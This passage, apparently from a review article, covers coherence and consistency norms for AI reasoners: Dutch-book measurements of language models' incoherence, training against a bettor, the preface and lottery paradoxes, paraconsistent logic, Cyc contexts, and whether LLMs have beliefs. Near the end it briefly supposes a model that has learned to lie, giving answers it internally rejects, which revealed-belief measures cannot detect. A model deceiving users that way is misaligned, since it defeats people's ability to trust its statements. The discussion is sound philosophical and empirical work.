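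A graph shows why this always works for two such statements. With the credence in p on one axis and the credence in not-p on the other, the coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0), which is the truth if p is true, to (0, 1), which is the truth if p is false. The incoherent pair lies off the line, and its nearest point on the line is (0.6, 0.4). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving there reduces the squared distance to both ends by 0.02. A coherent pair cannot be improved in this way, because moving along the line towards one end means moving away from the other, and leaving the line only adds distance. Dragonevskiy gives a similar proof for larger sets of statements, extending a 2009 result by Predd and colleagues.

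The result depends on how one measures error. If the penalty were the plain gap instead of its square, the incoherent pair 0.7 and 0.5 and the coherent pair 0.6 and 0.4 would each score 0.8 if p is true and 1.2 if it is false, so coherence would bring no gain. In a three-horse race, coherence would increase the error. A credence of 1/3 in each horse gives a total error of 4/3 whichever wins, while a credence of 0 in all three, which is incoherent because one horse must win, gives a total of 1.

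Defenders answer that the plain gap is a bad measure because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who is 70% sure of a statement would expect an error of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. If the gap is squared, the expected errors are 0.21 and 0.30, and the honest report has the lowest expected error. Statisticians call a measure proper if it rewards honesty in this way. A critic can still object that this favors coherent credences from the start, since the calculation takes the reasoner's own probabilities for granted. The objection has force against a proof meant to assume nothing, but it matters less to an engineer, who needs a proper measure anyway to avoid rewarding a model for overstating its confidence.

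A second worry is that the credences that beat an incoherent pair in every case may not fit the evidence. Suppose p is "the next ball is red", and the reasoner knows that a machine will draw it at random from a bag in which 70 of the 100 balls are red. The evidence supports credences of 0.7 in p and 0.3 in not-p, but the pair that beats 0.7 and 0.5 in every case is 0.6 and 0.4. The best reply is that the argument shows only that 0.7 and 0.5 is a mistake. The reasoner should use the evidence to choose a replacement. Given the 70% chance of red, the expected squared error is 0.46 for the original pair, 0.44 for 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.42 for 0.7 and 0.3.

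The last row of the table shows that a coherent reasoner can be less accurate than an incoherent one. The reasoner with credences of 0.1 and 0.9 is coherent, but if p is true, its error is nearly five times that of the incoherent reasoner. The argument shows that each incoherent set of credences has a better coherent alternative, not that coherent reasoners are more accurate than incoherent ones.

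### Betting against fifteen language models

Andrews and Sarkar used de Finetti's theorem to measure how far language models are from coherence. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and picked two shares for each, giving 100 "stock-days". For each stock-day, they showed a model the previous 60 daily returns, usually without naming the company. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at minus one, zero and plus one standard deviation. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "the return is below zero". The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session, as if 14 different users had asked.

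A computer then searched for the most profitable Dutch book by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best choice when the goal and the limits are all weighted sums. The measure of incoherence is the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked, which can be calculated without knowing what the shares did. It is also the smallest margin within which the stated probabilities can be adjusted to make the whole set coherent. In the example above, raising 0.4000 and 0.3833 by 0.011 each and lowering 0.8167 by the same amount makes the numbers add up.

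The study made 365,100 queries across 15 models and several variations. Most went to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that Andrews and Sarkar chose partly because early trials had suggested it was unusually coherent. A bettor could guarantee an average profit of about 0.002 per unit staked against its probabilities, the lowest of the 15. The profit reached at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and 0.01 on six, and rounding could explain at most 0.00005 of it. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, 0.199, so its probabilities needed adjustments of up to 20 percentage points to become coherent. Several models released in 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell between these two, so newer models did not always do better on this test.

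The models differed far less in accuracy. Their Brier scores ran from 0.197 to 0.216, where answering 0.5 to every question would score 0.25. Nobody predicts daily share returns well, so the models had little room to differ. Even so, the rankings by coherence and by accuracy were close, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. This fits the accuracy argument, but results from 15 models and one kind of question can't show that coherence causes accuracy. More capable models may do better at both. Some of the models may also have seen the actual returns in training, which could have improved their accuracy scores.

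Incoherence grew when the events had more logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar put two shares in the same prompt and compared the events for each share alone with a larger set that included joint events, such as both shares falling sharply. Adding the joint events raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024 on average. Because extra events can never lower this measure, Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Some of these sets contained all the joint events that add up to one of the single events, while others spread the joint events around. The connected sets gave higher profits, by about 0.001 for two shares and 0.002 for two days.

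Remarks unrelated to the forecast had a larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes to the question, and most of the notes increased incoherence, some about tenfold. A remark about having had coffee that morning and one about a phone battery at 70% both increased it. The largest increases came from a note saying the user felt optimistic about the share and one saying the user's gut feeling was 70%. A reasonable forecaster might treat optimism as a clue about the share, but would then shift all 14 probabilities together and keep them coherent.

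A summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range made GPT-OSS-120B more coherent, but telling it to count those returns itself made it much less coherent, as did a news headline about the company. Asking about all 14 events in a single query removed nearly all the incoherence. The model can evidently give coherent answers when it sees the related questions together, but it doesn't work out those related questions when it sees only one. Averaging repeated answers helped little, because the model gave the same answer on all five attempts in 95% of cases.

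Andrews and Sarkar warn that coherent beliefs can be inaccurate. A forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is coherent, and no bettor can construct a Dutch book against them. A forecaster with no opinions can also be coherent. Li and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses between three labels and always answers 1/3 to "is it this label?" and 2/3 to "is it one of the others?". Its answers satisfy every law they test but give no information about any particular case.

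### Other tests of the probability laws

Li and colleagues tested simpler relations than those between share returns. They took 160 items from two public datasets, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied, and asked both whether each label applied and whether it did not. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, with its reasoning mode switched off. The two probabilities for each label should add up to 1. Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen's were off by 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities out, and by 0.293 when they were taken from its next-token probabilities for "yes" and "no". A Dutch book on a statement and its negation earns half of this error per unit staked, so a bettor would earn 0.032 per unit even at Jev's average error.

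The errors differed by model and method. Under the next-token method, Qwen answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When it wrote out its probabilities, it leaned towards accepting both. Jev gave too much probability to individual labels, so its credences in the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Jev's errors were largest where it was least confident, while Qwen's next-token probabilities were no more coherent where it was confident.

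*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven newer models on a harder relation, the law of total probability. In one item, several news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often some of them have been right before. It first estimates the probability of closure directly. In separate sessions, it then estimates the probability that one source, the Gazette, is careful (the correct value is 0.258), and the probability of closure if the Gazette is careful (0.114) and if it is careless (0.374). Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307, so the direct estimate should also be 0.307.

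The most coherent models were GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, whose two routes to an answer differed by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Potash's main measure is log-odds, a scale on which a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. On that scale, the two models' average gaps were 0.08 and 0.12. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap, 0.37, which is about nine percentage points near 50%.

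Potash also reworded some questions to see which gaps persisted. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Gemini's mostly persisted, which suggests a real conflict between its judgements. The persistent gaps differed from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them.

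These gaps were a useful warning of error. Within each of the seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62), partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be near the truth. But the gap doesn't show which answer is wrong. When the gap was large, the indirect calculation was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku.

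The tests show that current models are not fully coherent and that the size of the problem depends on the question. Their results for simple relations seem to conflict. The seven models in Potash's test gave probabilities for the possible states of a case that typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. Li and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which GPT-5's credences in a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1, but their own results for Qwen were much worse. Reasoning may account for some of the difference, since Potash's models reasoned before answering and Qwen did not, but the models and questions also differed.

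Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning greatly helped models update their credences in response to new evidence. Bayes' rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, determines how much a piece of evidence should change a credence. The models generally broke this rule, but did far better once they could reason at length and run code. Potash found no such benefit from longer reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used only 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent models used between 4,400 and 7,200. When the same model reasoned longer about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more coherent. The two findings are compatible if some reasoning helps a great deal and more of it adds little.

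### Training a model against a bettor

Developers could also use the guaranteed profit as a penalty in training, since a program can calculate it without knowing the right answers. Andrews proposes this, and Dragonevskiy tried it in a September 2026 preprint. The single-author preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its experiments use small models and statements built from templates.

Dragonevskiy first gives a reason to expect incoherence from ordinary pre-training. Imagine a training text by two authors who write equally often, one of whom asserts p while the other denies it. Each uses a favourite style 70% of the time and the other's favourite the rest of the time. A model that predicted this text as well as possible would give p a probability of 0.7 in one style and 0.3 in the other. A bettor could sell the model a ticket on p for 0.7 in the first style, buy it back for 0.3 in the second,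 and keep 0.4 whether or not p is true. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the predictions are already optimal. Style is evidence of who wrote the training text, but a user's choice of style is not evidence about p, and nothing in pre-training teaches the model to ignore it.

In the proposed training, a bettor looks for Dutch books on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two question formats, and the model receives a penalty equal to the bettor's guaranteed profit. Dragonevskiy applied this to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, alongside ordinary training on facts. The median profit on negations fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for copies trained only on facts. But in two of the four runs, the models sacrificed truth for coherence and did no better than chance on questions that required a short chain of reasoning. Some credences had drifted to 0.5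 on everything, while others had become extreme and were consistent with one another but not with the facts.

Adding a squared-error penalty on statements of known truth mostly fixed this. In ten further runs, the median profit on negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 without the two penalties. The average profit from asking in two formats fell from 0.116 to 0.041. Accuracy on facts the models had not trained on was 84.8%, slightly above the 83.2% of the comparison runs. The squared-error penalty alone lowered the profit on negations to 0.118 but did not reduce the disagreement between formats.

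Another method, which takes less compute, is to leave the model unchanged and adjust its answers to the nearest coherent set. On an untrained model, this raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on pairs of a statement and its negation, but lowered it by 3.3 points on pairs of equivalent questions. Such a loss is consistent with the accuracy argument, under which the adjustment guarantees a smaller squared error but not a larger share of right answers.

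Results were less reliable in a model with seven billion parameters. Its accuracy on factual questions fell to near chance in one run in four, though a few later runs with other settings avoided this. The original version of that model already had a median profit close to zero on the main test. It was almost completely confident about nearly everything, much like the dogmatic forecaster that Andrews and Sarkar warn about. Dragonevskiy doesn't claim that training against a bettor reduces hallucination, and the bettor could win nothing from a model that believed the Earth was flat and adjusted all its other credences to match.

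## The case for tolerating some inconsistency

A reasoner with coherent credences can doubt each of its claims a little without contradicting itself, but it often has to state things outright. A reference book, for example, either gives a date or leaves it out, and few readers want a probability attached to every sentence. On the tolerant view, a fallible reasoner that accepts many statements should expect some of them to conflict, and should manage the conflicts it can't easily remove.

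### The preface paradox

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, describes an author who believes every statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes, and admits in the preface, that at least one statement in this one is false. These beliefs can't all be true, yet each is well supported, and an author who claimed to have made no mistakes would seem rash.

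Suppose a book makes 1,000 claims, each 99% likely to be true, and that a mistake in one claim has no bearing on the others. The author should expect about ten errors. The chance that all the claims are true is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. The admission that at least one claim is false is therefore 99.996% likely to be true, so it is far less likely to be wrong than any of the claims. An author willing to print the claims has no good reason to leave out the admission.

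The result depends on how the errors are related. Suppose instead that all 1,000 claims came from a single atlas, which had a 99% chance of being entirely right and a 1% chance of being entirely wrong. The expected number of errors would still be ten, but there would be a 99% chance that every claim was true. The admission would therefore probably be false. A language model's claims presumably fall between these extremes, because many come from the same sources.

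*Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson 2012) compares the drawbacks of three ways the author could restore consistency. Deleting the admission would mean ignoring the evidence of past mistakes. Deleting claims would shrink the book drastically: at an error rate of one in 100, an author who wanted a 95% chance of having no errors could keep only five of the 1,000 claims. Rechecking is the best option, but to reach the same 95% with all 1,000 claims, the author would have to cut the error rate to about one in 19,500. Makinson recommends rechecking only while the effort is bearable, because each round finds fewer mistakes than the last. An author who then stops and publishes still has inconsistent beliefs.

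In 1965 Makinson cautiously suggested that each of the author's beliefs was rational but the whole set was not, so an author who wanted a rational set would have to change it. He called this implication "perhaps unwelcome". In the later paper, he accepts that a reasoner may sometimes keep the whole set.

### The lottery paradox

The American philosopher Henry Kyburg first presented a similar result, based on exact probabilities, in 1959. His paradox is a problem for any system that accepts every claim whose probability passes a fixed level.

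Suppose a system accepts every statement that is more than 95% likely, and a fair lottery has 100 tickets and one winner. "Ticket 1 will lose" is 99% likely, so the system accepts it, along with the same statement about each of the other tickets. It also accepts that one ticket will win, because the rules guarantee it. The system now has 101 beliefs that can't all be true.

Closure turns these beliefs into an outright contradiction by requiring the system to accept "tickets 1 and 2 will both lose", then the same for tickets 1 to 3, and so on. By the tenth ticket, the combined statement is only 90% likely, so the system has to accept a statement that fails its own standard for acceptance. By the hundredth, it has to accept that no ticket will win, although it also accepts that one will. The principle of explosion then commits it to every statement in its language.

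Raising the threshold doesn't prevent the inconsistency, because a large enough lottery produces it at any threshold below certainty. A system that accepts whatever is more than 95% likely becomes inconsistent with 21 tickets, and one that requires more than 99% does so with 101. *A Review of the Lottery Paradox* (2007) restates Kyburg's 1961 example with 1,000 tickets, and the version Makinson quotes has a million.

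A designer therefore can't keep the threshold, closure and consistency together. The designer could drop the threshold and accept only what is certain, but Kyburg replied that this would leave a reasoner with almost no beliefs about the world. Other philosophers have tried to keep high probability as the normal standard while making exceptions for cases like lotteries. Douven and Williamson (2006) argue in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox* that a broad class of these formal repairs fails, because they reduce to the rule that a probability of 1 is enough for acceptance, which doesn't help with anything less certain.

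Refusing to form beliefs about individual tickets also causes practical problems. Makinson gives the example of someone whose friend is spending far too much on lottery tickets. If that person won't believe that the tickets will lose, they have weaker grounds for objecting.

Kyburg responded by giving up part of closure, the rule that anyone who accepts two statements must also accept the two combined. A system that follows Kyburg still has 101 beliefs that can't all be true, so it is inconsistent. But it never has to accept that no ticket will win, so it avoids the contradiction that leads to explosion.

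A reasoner that never combined its beliefs could do very little. A program that plans deliveries has to combine "the shop is open" with "the van is free" before it can send a driver. Makinson's solution is to allow combination but keep track of how the risk of error grows. The chance that a combined statement is false is never greater than the sum of the chances that its parts are false. If two claims are each 99% likely, the chance that both are true is at least 98%, and for five such claims it is at least 95%, whether or not their errors are related. A system whose conclusions must be at least 95% likely can therefore combine five of these claims, but to add a sixth it would need more probable claims or more information about how their errors are related. In the lottery the risks add up in full because only one ticket can win, so the statement that all 100 tickets will lose has no chance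 of being true.

### Limits of time and memory

Makinson's author knows about the inconsistency, but most reasoners will never find all the inconsistencies in their beliefs. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks a set of beliefs for consistency by trying every combination of true and false. Ten independent statements have 1,024 combinations, and each further statement doubles the number. Even if the computer tested each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton, it could not check 138 statements in 20 billion years.

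The example uses a very slow method. Modern programs can often check thousands of statements quickly, because real problems tend to have patterns the programs can exploit. But these programs need the statements in a formal language, which rules out most of what people and language models believe or say.

Cherniak asked how rational a creature has to be to count as having beliefs at all, and concluded that it need only remove some of the inconsistencies among them. This standard is very low, since someone who corrected one trivial contradiction a year might meet it. It sets a minimum for having beliefs and is not a target for designers.

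In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman distinguished logic from reasoning. Logic determines which statements can't all be true, but not what a person should do after finding a contradiction in their beliefs. The person may have no time to trace the problem, or no idea which belief to give up. In such cases, Harman thought, it can be reasonable to keep the beliefs for now and avoid inferences that rely on the contradiction.

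Harman also rejected closure as a rule for reasoning, because it would fill a limited memory with trivia. "Canberra is Australia's capital" implies "Canberra is Australia's capital or pigs can fly" and endless similar statements, which nobody has a reason to store.

### Turing and Minsky on fallible machines

The computing pioneer Alan Turing made a similar argument about machines. In a talk to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, an early computer he had helped to design, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (Turing, 1947, *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*).

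Turing was answering an objection based on a proof that, for certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort all formulas into the provable and the unprovable. A machine that attempts this without ever making a mistake must sometimes give no answer, whereas a human mathematician would look for new methods. Turing replied that designers could let the machine give occasional wrong answers instead. Mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new methods, and other people give them another chance, so he asked for "fair play" for machines.

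The remark is about wrong answers, not contradictions, so it counts against a strict ban on falsehood but has little bearing on consistency. Its scope is also narrower than it sounds, because the theorems rule out a machine that answers every question of certain kinds without error. They do not imply that a machine must sometimes be wrong about the capital of Australia, or that making more mistakes makes a machine more intelligent.

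Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, denied in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974) that consistency was "necessary or even desirable in a developing intelligent system". He was criticizing programs that stored knowledge as separate statements and used general laws of logic to derive conclusions from them. He thought that nobody had made this work with a realistically large set of statements, and that nobody would.

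One of Minsky's examples is nearness. It seems right that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C. But each house on a long road is near the next one, so applying the rule repeatedly would imply that the first house is near one a hundred miles away. People keep the rule and stop applying it after a few steps. The programs Minsky criticised could not do this, because they allowed every deduction their rules permitted. Adding statements didn't help, since a new statement could only add conclusions, never block them. Minsky contrasts such programs with a famous mathematician who, when told that one more step would lead his proof to a paradox, replied that he would not take that step.

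Makinson's way of counting risk sets a limit of this sort for probable statements. Minsky acknowledged that he had no equivalent for nearness. He proposed that a system should handle conflict well and learn from its mistakes, but he supported this with examples, not experiments. Doyle's maintenance system, published five years later, also addressed part of his complaint without tolerating contradictions, because it could withdraw conclusions when new information contradicted them.

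### Recording a conflict without spreading it

A system that stores contradictions needs protection from explosion, the inference of any statement from a contradiction. In "How a Computer Should Think" (1977), the American logician Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for a computer that answers questions using several sources, any of which may be wrong. The computer gives each statement one of four marks to record what the sources have said about it: told true, told false, both or neither.

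Suppose a delivery firm's database takes information from a shop's website and from the shop's owner:

| Statement | Website | Owner | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop is open today | True | False | Both |
| The shop sells fireworks | No information | False | Told false |
| The shop accepts cards | True | True | Told true |
| The shop has a back door | No information | No information | Neither |

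The mark of a longer statement depends on the marks of its parts. Putting "not" in front of a statement swaps "told true" and "told false", so the negation of a statement marked "both" is also marked "both". An "or" statement counts as told true if at least one part does, and as told false if both parts do. An inference is valid only if its conclusion counts as told true whenever all its premises do. For this purpose "both" counts as told true, as it does in TPTP's *Belnap's First Degree Entailment (FDE) Logic*, a page from a library of test problems for theorem provers.

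Let p be "the shop is open today" and q be "the shop sells fireworks". The two steps by which a contradiction implies everything now have different results:

1. From p, the computer infers "p or q". This is still valid, because the website's support for p is also support for "p or q".
2. From "p or q" and not-p, classical logic infers q. Both premises count as told true, but q has only the mark "told false", so Belnap's logic blocks the step.

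Classical logic infers q from "p or q" and not-p, because not-p rules out p. Suppose p is the claim that the shop is open and q is a claim about fireworks. In the firm's database, the owner's denial of p does not cancel the website's assertion of it, and "p or q" is supported only by p. Lewis (1982), in *Logic for Equivocators*, confirms that both this inference and explosion, the derivation of any statement from a contradiction, fail when p is both true and false and q is only false. The firm can therefore see that its sources disagree about whether the shop is open and still get a clear answer about fireworks.

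This approach gives up a very ordinary inference. If the keys are in the coat or the bag, and the coat is empty, it no longer follows that they are in the bag. A program could recover many such inferences by checking the marks first. If "the keys are in the coat" is marked only "told false", but "the keys are in the coat or the bag" counts as told true, then "the keys are in the bag" must also count as told true.

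TPTP also notes that Belnap's logic has no "if ... then" connective. The usual substitute for "if p then q" is "not-p or q", but getting from p to q would then require the step that Belnap's logic blocks. The related relevance logics do have such a connective, and they generally require the first part of an "if ... then" statement to have some bearing on the second. According to *Relevance Logic in Computer Science*, Shapiro and Wand suggested in 1976 using a relevance logic in AI reasoning systems, partly because they thought an implication should also be a useful rule of inference. Belnap's logic and relevance logics both belong to the paraconsistent family that Wright rejects in his abstract.

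*On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* objects that Belnap's marks conflate whether a statement is true with the information a computer has about it. For example, the database has no information about the back door, so "the shop has a back door" and its negation are both marked "neither". So is "the shop has a back door or it doesn't", although that statement is certainly true. The mark accurately records what the two sources have said, but it would mislead anyone who took it to show whether the statement is true.

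### Dividing a knowledge base

Another way to contain contradictions is to keep classical logic and separate the statements. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, aimed to write down common sense by hand and eventually recorded about a million general statements. One was that you can usually see people's noses, which is false in total darkness. *CYC* (Lenat 1995) explains that the program puts each statement into one or more contexts, which differ in their assumptions. A context that assumes adequate light can contain the statement about noses, while one that assumes darkness contains "you cannot see anything". Lenat compares the contexts to the plates in a suit of armour, which are individually rigid but flexible together.

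*Microtheories*, which uses another name for these contexts, describes each as internally consistent, though two contexts may contain incompatible facts. For example, a system could have both an everyday theory of physics and a more formal one. As long as the program reasons within one context at a time, it can't derive a contradiction from a conflict between two contexts.

Cyc originally kept all its facts and rules in a single "flat" world. Lenat (1998), in *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, recalls that this became increasingly difficult. In 1989, when Cyc passed 100,000 rules, the team divided it into hundreds of contexts.

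The division caused new problems. To use a statement in a different context, the program had to bring along any assumptions that the two contexts did not share. This took so much computation that the team allowed it only in trivial cases. If one context contained "if p then q" and another contained p, a user who asked about q in a third context might get no answer. The staff also found it hard to decide where each new statement belonged. In a 1998 paper, Lenat proposed describing contexts by 12 features, such as time, place and culture, which he expected to make both tasks easier.

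Contexts work best when both statements are true under their own assumptions. They would suit the 1920 newspaper that placed Australia's Parliament in Melbourne and the current one that places it in Canberra. They are less suitable when a website and an owner give conflicting information about the same shop on the same day. Separating the two claims would prevent explosion, but one of them would still be wrong. Cyc had another method better suited to such disagreements, which treated most statements as true by default and weighed the arguments for and against a conclusion.

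### When a contradiction should raise an alarm

Defenders of the strict view reply that tolerating a contradiction means tolerating an error. At least one of the conflicting statements is false, and if the system runs smoothly anyway, its operators have less reason to find out which. Cyc's history gives this worry some support. The team intended to list the assumptions behind each context, but Lenat reports that the staff wrote very few of these lists because they had little short-term benefit. Operators could neglect a list of unresolved conflicts for the same reason.

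*Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991), a doctoral dissertation, defends a position between the strict and tolerant views. It argues that a person can rationally believe an inconsistent set of statements, but not one they know to be inconsistent. This position would allow unnoticed contradictions, but not those of Makinson's author. The author would have to change something, but would still not know which ten claims are false. Deleting claims at random would remove about 99 true ones for every false one.

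Against the strict view, defenders of tolerance argue that a recorded conflict can prompt more inquiry than a hasty repair. The delivery firm can search its database for every statement marked "both" and phone the shops concerned. If the program had kept only the claim from the more trusted source, the database would be consistent, but nobody would know there was anything to check. This benefit depends on somebody acting on the record, for example by holding back deliveries until a conflict is settled. It also requires a record that users can read, which the small models that Pham and colleagues trained on contradictory biographies did not provide. Those models became less certain of their answers, but this showed up in their internal probabilities rather than in a list of conflicts.

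Makinson proposes tolerating a known inconsistency only if it takes a large number of statements to produce the conflict and removing it would have serious drawbacks. His rule for adding risks explains why the number matters. If a group of statements can't all be true, at least one is certainly false, so their risks of being false must add up to at least 100%. When two statements conflict, at least one therefore has a 50% or greater chance of being false. The conflict in the preface takes all 1,000 claims as well as the admission, so each claim can still be 99% likely to be true.

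Designers can use the same arithmetic as a test. If a system accepts only statements that it considers more than 95% likely, a conflict among 20 or fewer of them proves that it has overrated at least one. Such a conflict deserves investigation even if larger ones do not. In the meantime, the delivery firm can stop relying on either claim about the shop's hours, which would make one parcel late. The preface's author would have to withdraw nearly the whole book.

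## Whether the norms should bind a model's beliefs or its statements

A language model produces statements that people can read and check against one another, but it also has internal states, and some philosophers and engineers think that a few of these are beliefs. If the norms bind beliefs, people have to identify the model's beliefs before they can tell whether it has broken a norm. Developers can already test statements, but a model whose statements pass every test may still mislead people.

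### Why a text predictor may have no beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues start by asking whether norms of rationality apply to language models at all. A person with contradictory beliefs falls short of such a norm, but a toaster can't, because no such norm applies to it. To call a model's inconsistency a failure of rationality, a critic must first show that these norms apply to the model as they do to a person.

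One might answer that language models know a great deal, and that nobody can know something without believing it. Hofweber and colleagues think this is too quick, because people can learn from things that know nothing. A walker can tell from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but the snow doesn't know. They grant that a model may have internal states that represent the world, and argue that in a model with only pre-training these states are still not beliefs:

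1. A belief, unlike an act of imagination, is defective if it is false, even when it is useful.
2. The standard for a model's internal states comes from the job they do. Pre-training adjusts them to predict text, so a state is defective only if it makes the predictions worse.
3. A false state can make the predictions better. The easiest way to predict a body of text might be to use a simplified and inaccurate picture of the world, and that picture would be doing its job.
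4. Truth is therefore not the standard for any of these states, so none of them is a belief.

They make a similar argument about contradictions. People learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, so inconsistent beliefs must misrepresent it. But a pre-trained model learns from text, which contains many contradictions, so on this view, requiring the model to be consistent would conflict with its task of learning that text.

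Developers can make truth part of a model's purpose in three ways. They can reward truthful answers in fine-tuning, which favours internal states that help produce such answers. They can connect the model to a camera, so that its states respond to what is in front of the camera. Or they can pre-train it on text selected for being true. Text that merely happened to be true would not give the model this purpose. Once truth is part of a model's purpose, the ban on contradictions applies to it, and so does Joyce's accuracy argument for coherent credences.

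Hofweber and colleagues don't extend this to updating by Bayes' rule, because they think it is unclear what would count as new evidence for a model without perception. When an engineer edits a model's parameters to correct a false belief, the change comes from outside and is neither rational nor irrational, but the model should still be consistent afterwards. Their doubt about evidence seems too strong for a model that reads documents in a prompt. Filbry and colleagues gave models evidence in prompts and measured how far the models' updates departed from Bayes' rule.

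### Problems with the argument

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply to the broader sceptical view that a system can't know anything if all it does is predict the next word. They argue that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth about some things. A model trained to predict text might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

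Hofweber and colleagues could accept all of this, since they allow that a pre-trained model may contain an accurate picture of the world. They deny only that an inaccuracy in the picture would be a fault in itself. But the comparison with evolution also gives a reason to doubt that claim. An ancestor who wrongly thought that every snake was deadly may have lived longer as a result, but the belief was still defective because it was false. If human states can have truth as their standard even though evolution favours whatever aids survival, Hofweber and colleagues need to explain why a text predictor's states can't. They acknowledge that the exact requirements for having this standard are unclear.

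They also worry about their own account of fine-tuning, because human raters reward what they believe to be true. Suppose all the raters think that Sydney is Australia's capital. They will reward the answer "Sydney", and training will strengthen the internal states that produce it. If the function of those states is to earn rewards, they are performing it well, and the standard that applies to them seems to be agreement with the raters. A defender could reply that the raters were trying to reward truth, and that their mistake doesn't change the purpose of the training, just as a teacher's marking error doesn't change the purpose of a lesson.

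That reply makes the standard depend on what the developers intended. Suppose two companies train models on the same text, with the same training procedure and random settings, but one chose the text because it was true and the other because it was cheap. The finished models will be identical. Oddly, on Hofweber and colleagues' account, the first may have beliefs while the second has none. A regulator could not tell by examining the models which one the norms applied to.

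The argument from contradictory text has a different weakness, which is that such text doesn't force a good predictor to have contradictory beliefs. A historian can describe both sides of a quarrel without contradicting herself. Similarly, a model can correctly predict that one author will call a shop open and another will call it closed. A contradiction appears only if someone asks the model directly whether the shop is open and treats its predictions as its own opinion. This removes one reason for exempting pre-trained models from consistency, but the conclusion about them still stands because it rests on what their states are for.

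### Measuring how strongly a model believes something

The laws of probability can bind a model's credences only if it has credences. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, whereas a credence applies to a whole statement. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by looking at the probabilities the model gives to different replies when the prompt asks whether a statement is true.

Suppose the question is "Is it the case that Canberra is Australia's capital?" A model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, and gives 0.04 to other ways of agreeing, such as "indeed". Replies that disagree have a total of 0.06. The remaining 0.40 goes to replies that avoid the question, for example by saying that an AI system can't discuss such matters. The probability of "yes" alone would understate the model's confidence, because "indeed" expresses agreement too. The total for agreement, 0.54, is also too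 low, because evasive replies take up probability without revealing any doubt about Canberra. Hofweber and colleagues therefore count only replies that agree or disagree:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here cr(p) is the credence in p, as(p) is the total probability of assent and ds(p) is the total probability of dissent. In the example, the credence is 0.54 divided by 0.60, or 0.90. A researcher can approximate the credence using just the probabilities of "yes" and "no", but needs to test how accurate this is for each model.

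The definition of a model's credence excludes replies such as "I am certain that p". A rational model should say this only when its credence in p is high, and researchers will want to check whether a given model follows that rule. If the reply helped to determine the credence, the check would be partly circular. The definition also doesn't require dissent from p to equal assent to not-p. If a model had a credence of 0.90 in "Canberra is Australia's capital" and 0.20 in "Canberra is not Australia's capital", the two would add up to 1.10, and the definition would correctly show that the model was incoherent.

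Other ways of eliciting credences can give different results. Li and colleagues' next-token method is close to the shortcut with "yes" and "no", and its results differed from the probabilities the same model wrote out. The two methods can't both accurately measure one set of credences, and the definition alone gives no reason to trust the first over the second.

Hofweber and colleagues point out a more basic limit, which is that their formula would fail for a model that had learned to lie. The formula measures what they call revealed belief, or belief as shown in answers to questions. If a model believed that Canberra was the capital but was nearly certain to answer "no" when asked, the formula would give it a credence near 0. To detect the lie, a researcher would need evidence of the belief that didn't come from the model's text, and Hofweber and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can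 get it. Because the formula infers the belief from the answer, a plain "yes" or "no" will nearly always look sincere. This makes the formula of little use for enforcing the sincerity rule, under which a system must not assert what it internally rejects.

### Two requirements on the same model

Hofweber and colleagues find it hard to interpret a model's contradictions, even when the model is honest. A typical chatbot is pre-trained on text that contains contradictions and then fine-tuned for truthfulness. On their account, pre-training requires the model to reflect that text, including its contradictions, while fine-tuning requires it to be consistent. If the model then contradicts itself, this may be a failure of rationality or a result of learning the text well.

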